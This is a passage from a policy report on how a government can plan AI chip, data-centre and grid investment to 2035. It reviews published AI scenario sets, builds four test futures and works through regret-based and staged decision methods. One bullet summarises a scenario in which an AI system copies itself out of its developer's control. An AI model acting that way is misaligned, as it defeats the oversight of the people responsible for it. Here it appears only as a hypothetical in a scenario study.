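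A grid connection queue can shrink quickly once rules change. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports from NESO figures that reform cut Britain's whole connection queue from more than 700 GW to 283 GW. Most of the projects that lost a fixed date had opted out of a firm offer.

### What should a government measure each year?

Even Britain's present capacity is uncertain. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 2 GW. But the chief executive of VIRTUS, a data-centre company, told MPs that its 225 MW was about 23% of Britain's installed IT capacity, which implies a total of about 1 GW. He may have been counting only part of the market. British statistics have no industrial classification for data centres, so researchers depend on private databases, as CITP did for *Mapping the UK's data centres build out* (2026). *Inside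 the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) found that much of the existing capacity is unused. If so, a forecast that compares demand only with new construction overstates the shortage.

The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, first published in 2023, found that no country had enough data on its AI compute or a targeted plan for it. It recommends planning along three dimensions: capacity, effectiveness and resilience. An Nvidia vice-president and a co-founder of Anthropic were among the three chairs of the expert group behind it, so two of the three came from companies that sell chips or AI. Its advice to measure first is still sound, and could reveal that a country needs less than vendors suggest. An annual survey on these lines might collect:

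| OECD dimension | What to collect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Chips by model and year, IT load, and peak and average power at each site | Shows what exists and how much is idle |
| Capacity | Compute that domestic users rent abroad | Shows demand that domestic data centres don't serve |
| Effectiveness | Tokens and chip-hours per task in public services, and waiting times for researchers | Replaces the weakest inputs in bottom-up estimates |
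| Resilience | Owner, supplier and governing law for each essential service, with results of cut-off tests | Shows what would keep running |

Planners also need a register of future projects, with one entry per project even if the developer has applied for several sites. Each entry should record the customer, equipment orders and finance.

A government should treat waiting lists for public computers as cautiously as grid queues. DSIT cites a public research cluster that was oversubscribed by 350%, but researchers ask for more when the machines are free or subsidised. Charging even a small part of the cost, or asking applicants to rank their projects, would show how much of that demand is urgent.

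A government may have to require data-centre developers to answer its surveys. NESO began with a voluntary survey in November 2025, then sent a mandatory request to projects in the transmission queue in March 2026. A survey of sites of 50 MW or more would cover 98% of the data-centre capacity in Britain's queue by reaching about 257 projects. But it would miss most of the data centres already running in Britain, where the average size in 2025 was 12 MW.

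The government should also publish each year's forecast beside what happened, and record how many projects from each year's queue opened, how large they were and how much power they drew. After five years, planners could discount new requests using a measured failure rate instead of a consultant's judgement.

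## Which possible futures should a plan to 2035 be tested against?

A government should test its plans for AI hardware against four futures: a plateau in AI progress, steady growth, rapid acceleration and a cut-off in chip supply. Think tanks and governments have published many AI scenarios, but most focus on security, jobs or the contest between the United States and China. Few run to 2035, and few put numbers on chips or electricity.

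### How did researchers build the scenarios?

The most detailed set is *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It has five scenarios, each with two endings:

- Plateau: good training data and funding run short, and AI settles into narrow uses.
- Big AI: a few American companies sell capable AI agents and dominate the market.
- Diplomacy: an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control, and the shock pushes governments to cooperate.
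- Arms Race: the United States and China pull their AI companies into secret state projects.
- Take-off: AI automates its own research and keeps accelerating.

For *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) began with nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These give 512 combinations. They discarded those that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with comments from 20 outside experts. They gave no probabilities. The content dates from April 2025, three months before publication.

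The Centre for Future Generations considered chip shortages, a disruption in Taiwan and a global recession, but left them out of its nine factors because it saw them as causes of the others. That choice makes sense in a study of AI governance, but it is a problem for hardware planners, because these three are among the largest uncertainties they face when ordering chips and substations.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses a similar method with six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. Its five scenarios range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows after 2028, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work.

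*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) takes a simpler approach. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate. Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds.

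*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, first compares China's current position in AI with that of a "G7+" bloc that includes the EU, South Korea and Taiwan. It divides AI into eight layers, from raw materials to apps, and converts each side's market share into a score from 0 to 4. For example, a 98% share of the market for one type of chipmaking tool scores 3.9. The paper then describes two possible outcomes for 2035, called "Winning" and "Game Over".

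| Set | Main drivers | Runs to | What it offers a hardware planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Automated AI research, and how concentrated development is | 2028–2032 | Size of the largest training run each year |
| Government Office for Science | Capability, access, security, adoption, jobs and cooperation | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Compute shortages in its slower scenarios |
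| Sullivan and Feldman | Superintelligence, ease of copying and China's strategy | No date | When export controls are worth having |
| Goujon and colleagues | Cooperation between the United States and its allies | 2035 | Shares of chipmaking, and power supply in 2030 |

### What do they imply for chips and power?

Rhodium's scores show the G7+ bloc first and China second:

| Layer | Today | Winning, 2035 | Game Over, 2035 |
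|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 0.3 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 0.3 / 3.0 |
| Energy | 1.3 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 2.6 |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 1.8 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 / 0.9 | 3.4 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 1.4 |
| AI models | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.4 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 3.1 |
| Networks | 2.3 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 1.4 | 1.7 / 2.3 |
| Connected devices | 1.2 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 2.8 |
| Apps and services | 3.1 / 0.8 | 3.5 / 0.5 | 2.6 / 1.3 |

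The index helps identify dependencies that people tend to miss when they discuss chips. For example, China produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which goes into the optical fibre that links AI servers.

It is less useful for estimating how many AI chips a country could make, because each score is an average. China's 0.6 for semiconductors combines 1.7 for older chips with 0.3 for the most advanced. Strength in older chips can't make up for a shortage of advanced ones, so a planner should look at the lowest score among the parts an AI chip needs.

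In Game Over, China's share of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips rises from 7% to 25%, and China makes half of the world's memory. But Goujon and colleagues contradict themselves on lithography. In the main text, China achieves a breakthrough equivalent to EUV by 2035, while in the appendix the lack of EUV still holds it back. Buyers would have a second source of leading chips only if China makes that breakthrough, so a plan that assumes a second source should also work without one.

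How much China gains from its surplus power depends on the efficiency of its chips. Rhodium calculates that China could power 280 GW of AI data centres by 2030, more than twice as much as the United States. Huawei's main system uses 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 for the same work, so those 280 GW would do the work of about 110 GW of GB200s. Rhodium assumes that this ratio will roughly hold, but Huawei's Horinger site already needs about seven times as much power as Nvidia's newer Rubin chips for the same work. At that ratio, 280 GW would do the work of only 40 GW of Rubin chips, and China would have far less compute than the United States even if Huawei could make enough chips to use all the power.

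The Centre for Future Generations puts numbers on training. In Plateau, the compute in the largest training run starts by growing 2.5-fold a year, and in Take-off 3.5-fold. The growth factor then shrinks by 30% a year in Plateau and 10% in Take-off. Starting from 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024:

- Plateau peaks in 2027: 4.6 × 10^26 × 2.5 × 1.75 × 1.225 ≈ 2.5 × 10^27
- Take-off in 2029: 4.6 × 10^26 × 3.5 × 3.15 × 2.84 × 2.55 × 2.30 ≈ 8.4 × 10^28

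That is a 34-fold gap, before the team adjusts for particular events. But it is of little use for estimating how many chips a country needs, because most countries will never host such a run and will use their hardware for inference.

Sullivan and Feldman give no numbers, but their question about copying is useful to anyone deciding whether to own hardware. The answer currently differs between software and hardware. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, while Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. A country can therefore count on getting good models soon after the leaders, but not on having a second supplier for the chips to run them.

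### Where do the authors' preferences shape the endings?

The two futures that Goujon and colleagues at Rhodium describe differ mainly in whether governments follow their advice to form a coalition that shares technical standards, pools demand and keeps Chinese suppliers out of sensitive networks. In all eight layers, the G7+ score rises or holds steady with the coalition and falls or holds steady without it. Neither future includes a mixed outcome, such as a strong alliance whose members still can't get enough electricity, or a divided one facing a China that fails to improve its chips. Mixed outcomes seem more likely than uniform ones, and they are harder to plan for.

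The Centre for Future Generations made a similar choice more openly. When it filtered its combinations, it dropped the one in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. Its reason was that misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely" that such a case would occur. A country that hopes to run open models on its own chips would want to restore that case.

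Sullivan and Feldman define success as an American advantage over China, so their worlds are of little use to a government whose main fear is losing access to American chips. But they are fair about export controls, which Sullivan helped to shape in office. They conclude that the controls bring less benefit, and could even hurt the United States, where breakthroughs are easy to copy and AI levels off. *AI National Security Scenarios*, which the Canadian think tank CIGI produced with the Canadian government, also recommends that governments act.

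The Government Office for Science avoids most of this problem by assuming in every scenario that the British government does not intervene. Officials can then add a policy and see what it changes.

### How soon do experts expect advanced AI?

Leading developers expect artificial general intelligence well before 2035. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), and defines it as a system with the full range of human mental abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance that a weaker version, "Minimal AGI", will arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both work for a company that sells AI, but recent measurements also point to fast progress. According to the Government Office for Science, the length of software task that leading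 models complete half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. The doubling time was seven months when the Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios.

Its Plateau scenario has matched events poorly as a result. In that scenario, an investment drought had stalled progress by late 2026, but four companies actually spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone. The Take-off scenario has been closer. It had AI doubling the pace of algorithmic research by mid-2026, with a shortage of compute limiting overall progress to 1.5 times its earlier speed. METR's estimate for Anthropic this autumn was about twofold, though it measured improvement on well-specified tasks. A plateau could still come, but a planner should date it from 2028 or later.

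In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly but argue that AI's effects will arrive more slowly, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. If they are right, a country's hospitals and ministries might need little extra hardware in 2030 even if Legg wins his bet. The Government Office for Science admits that its scenarios mostly assume that more capable AI leads to more use. A test future should therefore give separate values for AI capability and electricity demand, so that planners can vary one without the other.

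### Which shocks do the sets miss?

A loss of financing is the shock most likely to hit hardware directly, and the published scenarios include only mild versions of it. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 wipes out many start-ups, but the market has mostly recovered by 2030. In the happier ending of Plateau, investors start to return within about a year. Neither set of scenarios includes a lasting slump. Servers wear out or become obsolete in about five years, so if owners replaced only half of them, the world would lose half of its AI capacity in that time.

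A blockade or invasion of Taiwan appears mainly at the end of the Arms Race scenario, after years of escalation. Yet the Centre for Future Generations itself cites forecasters who put the chance of a Chinese invasion before 2035 at 30%. A risk that large belongs in every plan, whether or not AI causes the conflict. Goujon and colleagues include Taiwan in their list of what to watch, but don't model the loss of its chips in either of their futures.

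Diplomacy is the only scenario that traces the consequences of a legal limit on capability. The United States and China first ban the release of more capable models. In the better ending, a treaty then licenses a few companies and sets a capability ceiling that governments review each year. Before the treaty, companies may run their newest models only in their few most secure data centres, so access is scarce and expensive. A country with plenty of chips but only ordinary data centres would be shut out of the best AI. Planners can test for this by estimating the cost of bringing one site up to the required security standard.

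None of the sets treats a sudden gain in efficiency as a shock to hardware demand, though in Plateau small models move onto phones and laptops. Such a gain could lower or raise demand. If the compute needed per task fell tenfold, total demand for compute would fall by 60% if people used AI four times as much, and would double if they used it twenty times as much.

A new kind of chip is also missing. A design that didn't need high-bandwidth memory would remove the shortage that holds back both Nvidia and Huawei, and could make today's chips obsolete early, but grid connections and substations would keep most of their value.

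### Four test futures

The four futures below differ in ways that would change a hardware plan. Plateau, steady growth and rapid acceleration use the low, middle and high estimates of world capacity from earlier in this report. Electricity use is based on data centres running at 68% of capacity. The values for chip deliveries are assumptions chosen to stress-test a plan.

| Measure | Plateau | Steady growth | Rapid acceleration | Supply cut-off |
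|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in world compute, per year | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold | Just over twofold | None for two years, otherwise 1.8-fold |
| Share of a country's chip orders delivered | All, at falling prices | All, after a wait of 1–2 years | Half | None for two years |
| World AI capacity, end of 2030 | 80 GW | 210 GW | 370 GW | About 95 GW after an early cut-off |
| World AI capacity, end of 2035 | 120 GW | 330 GW | 700 GW | About 200 GW after a late cut-off |
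| Electricity used by AI data centres, 2035 | 700 TWh | 2,000 TWh | 4,200 TWh | 1,200 TWh after a late cut-off |
| Gain of the best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, per year | 6 points or fewer | About 14 points | 28 points or more | 4–8 points during the cut-off |

In the rapid acceleration future, factories can't keep up with demand, so the danger for most countries is rationing. The 50% in the table is based on the scenario in Europe 2031, in which the United States halves Europe's allocation.

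The capability values start from the present pace of 14 points a year. The low value, 6, was the pace of models without reasoning, and the high value, 28, is twice the present pace. A cut-off would slow progress without stopping it, because better methods would provide about 4 to 8 of the 14 points. This estimate assumes that each 2.72-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points. If training runs have grown 2.5-fold a year, like chip sales, compute has supplied about 6 of the 14 points. If they have grown four- to fivefold a year, the long-run rate that the Centre for Future Generations cites, compute has supplied about 10.

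The date of a cut-off matters as much as its length. If no leading chips reached anyone in 2029 and 2030, the world would end 2030 with less than half the capacity it expected. But servers last about five years, so nearly all of those running in 2035 would date from after the cut-off. If the factories survived and returned to full output in 2031, the world could still reach 330 GW by 2035. On the steady path, owners buy about 66 GW of servers a year between 2031 and 2035. A cut-off in 2033 and 2034 would leave only three years' worth of these purchases, or about 200 GW, plus any older machines that owners kept running. Damage to the factories would be far worse, since a new one takes three to four years to build.

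A planner should also test a cut-off that hits only one country, such as an export ban. In a worldwide cut-off, a country with 5% of the world's compute keeps about that share. If only that country loses supply while everyone else's compute grows 1.8-fold a year, its share falls to 1.6% in two years.

To apply the table, a government can start with the share of world capacity it wants. A country aiming for 3% in 2035 would need 3.6 GW in a plateau, 10 GW with steady growth and 21 GW in a rapid acceleration. If it prepared for steady growth but a late cut-off came instead, it would have buildings and power for 10 GW but chips for only about 6 GW.

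## How can a government choose investments without knowing which future will come?

A government that does not know which of the four test futures will come can choose a mix of investments that does tolerably well in all of them, and build it in stages. It also has to decide in advance which measurements will trigger the next stage and who must act on them. Oil companies and water managers have planned this way for decades. In one of the best-documented cases, planners on the Colorado River identified the danger correctly, but the states that share the river could not agree on how to respond.

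Ordinary cost-benefit analysis often assumes a single future. Deep South Challenge's *Decision making in our Uncertain World* (2023), a New Zealand guide to climate planning, lists the main alternatives. Narrative scenarios, robust decision making, adaptive pathways and real options are the most useful for AI hardware, and planners can combine them.

### Narrative scenarios

Narrative scenarios are the oldest and cheapest of these methods. Planners list the forces that could change their situation, pick the few that are important and unpredictable, and write several stories that combine those forces differently. Managers then check how each planned investment would fare in each story.

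The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack's planning team described a future in which oil exporters held back supply and the price rose sharply. The price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Shell was quicker than most competitors to switch from adding basic refining capacity to upgrading its existing refineries, while the industry as a whole built far more capacity than it needed. But Wack wrote in 1985 that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had really acted on the scenarios before the crisis.

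Writing scenarios costs little beyond staff time. The Centre for Future Generations says its AI scenarios took about eight months. But a few scenarios cover very little of what could happen. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) recall in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate electrically, another expected three hours to be a long day's work, and nobody at the time could have known which of them to believe.

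### Testing one plan in thousands of futures

Lempert and his co-authors worked at RAND, an American research organisation, and their answer was to let computers generate the futures. In robust decision making, analysts start from a proposed plan and search for the conditions that would make it fail:

1. Planners list the actions open to them, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures of success and the relationships that connect these.
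2. A computer model runs each plan in hundreds to millions of different futures.
3. Analysts calculate each plan's regret in each future, which is the best score that any plan achieves there minus the score of the plan in question.
4. They look for what the futures with high regret have in common.
5. They change the plan, often by adding actions that start only when a warning sign appears, and run it again.

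Analysts consider probabilities late in this process, if at all. Once they know which conditions would make a plan fail, they can work out how likely those conditions would have to be for another plan to be better.

According to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022), the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large federal dams in the American West, first explored these methods in a 2012 study of the Colorado River. The river supplies nearly 40 million people in seven states. With help from RAND, the bureau and the states simulated the river under 23,508 possible futures up to 2060, each combining a pattern of river flow, a level of demand and a set of operating rules.

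The existing rules failed the downstream states when the long-run average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) and the flow also averaged less than 13 million over eight consecutive years. The study then tested four packages of measures such as desalination, reuse and conservation. In each simulation, an imaginary manager started the next measure when the levels of the two main reservoirs and the flow of the past five years fell below set thresholds. In futures with declining flow, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, cost $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year.

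In follow-up work at RAND in 2015, Evan Bloom compared packages like these with two fixed plans. Keeping the existing rules led to high regret in dry futures, and building everything at once led to high regret in wet ones. Plans with triggers did better across the range of futures. But Bloom also found that the measures in the study would probably not be enough if the states believed there was a 30% chance of a severe decline in flow.

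The dry future arrived. Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts the average flow of the last seven years at 10.3 million acre-feet, 32% below the twentieth-century average, and the average since 2000 at 21% below it:

- average flow since 2000: 10.3 ÷ 0.68 × 0.79 ≈ 12 million acre-feet a year
- flow needed in the year before those seven to keep the eight-year average at 13 million: 8 × 13 − 7 × 10.3 ≈ 32 million

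The river almost never carries even 25 million in a year, so both of the study's danger conditions have come true.

The states adopted some of the measures that would do little harm whichever future came, but never agreed on the larger cuts. In June, Myskow (2026) reported in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* that their talks had deadlocked. On 21 August, when the two main reservoirs together held less water than at any time since 1963, the Interior Department (2026) issued its own operating rules for 2027 and 2028. The rules impose steep cuts on California, Arizona and Nevada, which can challenge them in court, according to KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026). Nevada has started litigation and Arizona has joined it. The Colorado River Research Group says the system for adapting to change "has collapsed".

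The simulations already covered a river this dry, so better modelling would not have prevented this. The simulated manager could start a project as soon as the water fell below a threshold, whereas seven states had to agree before anyone could act on the real river. Bloom's result also suggests that even prompt action might not have been enough.

Robust decision making has technical weaknesses too. Lempert and colleagues accept that it is most vulnerable to futures that the analysts leave out. It also depends on a good model. The Bureau of Reclamation had a detailed model of its reservoirs, but nobody has a tested model of how chip supply, AI capability and electricity demand affect one another. A ministry can still use the cost and growth figures in this report to test its plan against a few thousand futures in a spreadsheet, but it should treat the exercise as a search for weak points in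 the plan.

### Pathways with a use-by date

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, give timing more attention. Their method assumes that every measure will eventually stop being good enough, and they call that moment its adaptation tipping point. Planners estimate when each measure would reach that point in different futures and which measures could follow it. They draw the possible sequences as a metro map, where each station marks a chance to switch measures. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, describe the finished plan as a set of initial actions, long-term options and signals for when to use those options.

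The signal has to come early enough for the next measure to be ready in time. If a flood wall will be too low by 2050 and a new one takes 15 years to build, the government has to decide to build it by 2035.

Dutch planners have used pathways in the Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands against floods and drought and costs more than €1 billion a year. The country's largest lake, the IJsselmeer, drains into the sea at low tide, but this will stop working as the sea rises. In 2008 a government commission advised raising the lake by up to 1.5 metres, which would have meant rebuilding dikes and harbours all around it. In 2014 the government chose to keep the lake's winter level unchanged until at least 2050 and add pumps, leaving open the option of a smaller increase later. London's flood plan for the Thames works similarly. In 2023 the Environment Agency brought forward the date for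 raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

The main known problem is that signals of change can take decades to detect. Researchers could not show statistically until around 2022 that the North Sea had been rising faster since the early 1990s. Planners can also lose an option while they wait, for example if a town allows houses on land needed for a later flood defence.

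### Building in stages

Staged investment is how a real option works in practice. The builder pays a little extra now to make a later stage possible, sets a condition for going ahead with it, and accepts that the extra money may be wasted.

The bridge over the Tagus in Lisbon, which opened in 1966, shows how well building in room for later expansion can work. Its engineers made the foundations and towers strong enough for a railway deck that nobody yet needed. Portugal added the deck in the 1990s, and trains began to cross in 1999.

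In 1969 the Canadian government began taking nearly 400 square kilometres of land for Montreal's Mirabel airport, which it planned to expand in phases for decades. The first phase cost roughly C$500 million and opened in 1975. Airlines preferred the older airport closer to the city, and Mirabel never handled more than about 3 million passengers a year. The last passenger flight left in 2004, long after the government had given most of the land back. The government was right to build in phases, but it paid far too much for the option to expand, and thousands of people lost their homes or farms to make room for an expansion that never happened.

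### Which AI policies hold up across scenarios?

CFG's *AI Preparedness* looks for European policies that work in all five of the centre's AI scenarios. Seven staff members narrowed more than forty options to twenty. They separately scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also judged how each would perform in each scenario, and flagged an option as controversial if at least three of them saw serious risks in a particular scenario.

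CFG rates Special Compute Zones among its six most urgent options. In these zones, a government approves data centres and on-site power in advance, preferably at old coal plants with grid connections of 500 to 1,000 MW. Developers told the European Commission that permits can take more than 48 months. CFG argues that the zones create "optionality without over-commitment", because private companies build only if there is demand. CFG also lists a high-security public data centre, which it rates as less urgent and harder to do. Its list does not include chip factories. Reaching the EU's target of 20% of world chip production would cost more than €250 billion, and Europe would still depend on others for packaging and raw materials.

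The ranking is plausible, but the exercise is a weak test of it. All seven judges work for the same organisation, and they did not score costs. The published verdicts range from "critical" to "less urgent", with almost no cases where an option does harm, so almost any useful policy would pass and readers can't see what Europe would regret. None of the five scenarios centres on a supply cut-off or a financial slump. CFG acknowledges that the scores rest on judgement and are only indicative.

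### A worked example

Scoring each option in each future shows how much a government could regret choosing it. The illustrative scores below run from 0 (useless) to 10 (ideal) and assume that each option gets the same budget. The public cluster is a government-owned AI data centre. Ready sites are plots with permits and a grid connection, where private companies pay for the buildings and chips.

| Option | Plateau | Steady growth | Rapid acceleration | Supply cut-off | Average |
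|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cluster | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Ready sites and grid | 5 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Chip-plant subsidy | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Foreign compute contracts | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4.75 |

Foreign contracts do best in a plateau, when compute is cheap and suppliers want customers, but are worthless in a cut-off. The subsidy's score of 7 in a cut-off depends on the country also being able to package the chips and get memory for them, which few countries could do.

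To find the regrets, subtract each score from the best score in its column, which is 7 in a plateau and 8 in the other futures:

| Option | Plateau | Steady growth | Rapid acceleration | Supply cut-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cluster | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ready sites and grid | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Chip-plant subsidy | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Foreign compute contracts | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

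The government can rule out the subsidy, because the cluster scores at least as well in every future. Sites have the highest average but tie with the cluster on largest regret. Lempert and colleagues also use relative regret, which divides each regret by the best score in that future. This breaks the tie in favour of sites, whose largest relative regret is 50%, compared with 57% for the cluster.

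If the other three futures are equally likely, the cluster has the higher expected score only if the chance of a cut-off exceeds 37%. Some forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2035 at 30%, so a government that also fears an export ban could reasonably prefer the cluster.

A mix does better than either. If the government spends two thirds of the money on sites and one third on the cluster, and scores combine in proportion to spending, the results are:

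- plateau: (2 × 5 + 3) ÷ 3 ≈ 4.3, a regret of 2.7
- steady growth: (2 × 8 + 5) ÷ 3 = 7, a regret of 1
- rapid acceleration: (2 × 8 + 6) ÷ 3 ≈ 7.3, a regret of 0.7
- supply cut-off: (2 × 4 + 8) ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3, a regret of 2.7

The largest regret falls from 4 to about 2.7, while the average falls only from 6.25 to 6. Adding foreign contracts to the mix wouldn't reduce the largest regret any further.

A third of a cluster may not provide a third of its benefit. Suppose it is too small to run essential services and is worth nothing in a cut-off. The mix would then score only 2.7 in that future, for a regret of 5.3, and the government would have done better to buy either option alone. But if the first machines go to the most urgent work, a third of the cluster might provide half of the full benefit in a cut-off, which would reduce the regret there to 1.3. The largest regret would still be 2.7, now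 in the plateau, but the government could lower it by building a smaller cluster.

A government should therefore base the size of the cluster on the amount of work that must never stop. For a country with 100 MW of such work, the three 50 MW sites described earlier would cost $5.7 billion, and a two-to-one split would leave $11.4 billion for sites and grid.

The rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest also has faults, and Leonard Savage, the statistician associated with it, described several of them himself. Lempert and colleagues note that the rule can give too much weight to an unlikely disaster, and that people can manipulate the result by misstating how much weight they give to each future. Removing an option from the list can also change the result. In this example, deleting the foreign contracts lowers the best score in a plateau from 7 to 5. The cluster's largest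 regret is then 3 and the sites' is still 4, so the cluster wins outright, although nothing about either has changed. Officials should publish the full list of options and scores, and test whether the choice survives small changes.

The rule is also a poor fit for a leader who would risk heavy losses for a small chance of overtaking the leading countries. Most governments care more about avoiding the worst outcomes.

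### A pathway to 2035

The mix still needs dates. Take a country that has about 2 GW of data centres and wants to be able to host 3% of the world's AI capacity. Suppose it first builds grid capacity for 6 GW, which is 3% of 200 GW. If the world has 66 GW at the end of 2026, as Europe 2031 forecasts, and growth to 2030 is even, the world passes 200 GW at these times:

- plateau: never before 2035
- steady growth: late 2030
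- rapid acceleration: mid-2029

Electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive after they are ordered. So if growth is steady, the government would have to decide on the next stage by late 2027, before it could tell steady growth from the other futures. If growth accelerates rapidly, the deadline for that decision has already passed.

The government can delay its main decision by ordering the slowest parts early. If a 500 MW transformer costs about $10 million, the ten needed for the next 4 GW, including two spares, would cost about $100 million, compared with about $150 billion for the data centres they would serve. Once the permits and transformers are secured, the remaining work might take 18 months, so the main decision can wait until early 2029.

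By the end of 2028 the world would have about 73 GW of AI capacity in a plateau, 118 GW with steady growth and 156 GW in a rapid acceleration. The thresholds for 2028 are halfway between these values, and those for 2030 are set the same way.

| Date | World AI capacity | What the energy minister does |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | No threshold | Permits sites for 10 GW, builds grid capacity for 6 GW, orders transformers for the other 4 GW and starts the three public sites |
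| Early 2029 | Below 95 GW | Stops at 6 GW and passes the spare transformers to the grid operator |
| Early 2029 | 95–137 GW | Builds the second stage, to 10 GW, for late 2030 |
| Early 2029 | Above 137 GW | Builds the second stage and begins permits and orders for a third, to 21 GW |
| Early 2031 | Below 145 GW | Builds nothing more |
| Early 2031 | 145–290 GW | Completes the second stage if it hasn't begun, and stops at 10 GW |
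| Early 2031 | Above 290 GW | Completes the third stage by 2035 |
| 2033 | No threshold | Replaces the public servers that essential work needs, and others only if they were busy |

In a rapid acceleration, this country would still fall behind for a while. Its grid capacity would drop to about 1.8% of the world's AI capacity just before the second stage opened in late 2030. The second stage would raise that share to nearly 3%, but the share would slip again to about 2.3% before a third stage could open in early 2032. To avoid both dips, the country would have to build for about 13 GW now, and most of that capacity would go unused in a plateau.

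World capacity is hard to measure. An estimate 15% too low would make a rapid acceleration look like steady growth, since 156 × 0.85 ≈ 133. The minister therefore needs other signposts, which can change the plan between the fixed dates:

| Signpost | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index | More than 21 points in a year | The next review moves forward by 12 months |
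| Customers at ready sites | Signed contracts for less than half of the powered capacity | No new stage, whatever the world figure |
| Chip deliveries | Less than half of the chips due arrive for two quarters running, or a supplier country bans sales | Essential work gets first call on the public cluster, and owners keep old servers running |
| Use of the public cluster | Below 40% for a year | The operator rents out spare machines and orders no more |

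The numbers are starting points, and each country should recalculate them from its own target and lead times. The capability threshold is halfway between the gains in the steady growth and rapid acceleration scenarios.

The Colorado case shows why the plan names one person. In this example, the national statistics office publishes the readings every February, so that neither the minister nor the developers control them. The minister has 60 days to act or explain publicly why not. If the minister does neither, the response in the table takes effect automatically. Parliament approves the money for the first two stages in 2027, so that the minister doesn't have to spend a year looking for funds after a trigger is met.

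### Are adaptive plans too slow for AI?

A critic could fairly say that a method designed for dikes and reservoirs can't keep up with AI progress. If the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete keeps doubling every three months, it will grow 256-fold between a review in early 2027 and one in early 2029. Automated AI research could make progress even faster.

But the investments in this plan depend on how many chips and data centres exist, and these grow much more slowly than capabilities. Even in the rapid acceleration future, world capacity doubles about every 19 months between 2026 and 2030. Yearly readings are frequent enough to track this growth, and the capability signpost can trigger an earlier review.

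Most of the delay comes from construction and political bargaining. Under this plan, a reading takes about two months, the decision two more and the work 18, or 22 months in total. Without preparation, getting power alone takes 22 to 42 months. A government with a fixed plan would face the same construction times if its forecast proved too low, and would have no agreed point at which to acknowledge the error.

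The objection is right about anything that takes longer to get than the warning allows. A blockade might come with a few days' notice, while new chips take months to arrive even in normal times. In a rapid acceleration, a buyer who waits for proof would be ordering when only half of all orders are being filled. No signpost can solve this, so the plan is to start the public cluster in 2027 without waiting for one.

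Faster reviews would also let a minister cancel a project in any quarter, so lenders would charge more and transformer makers would have less reason to expand. A government should therefore finish each stage it begins, unless the customers for that stage disappear or chip deliveries stop.
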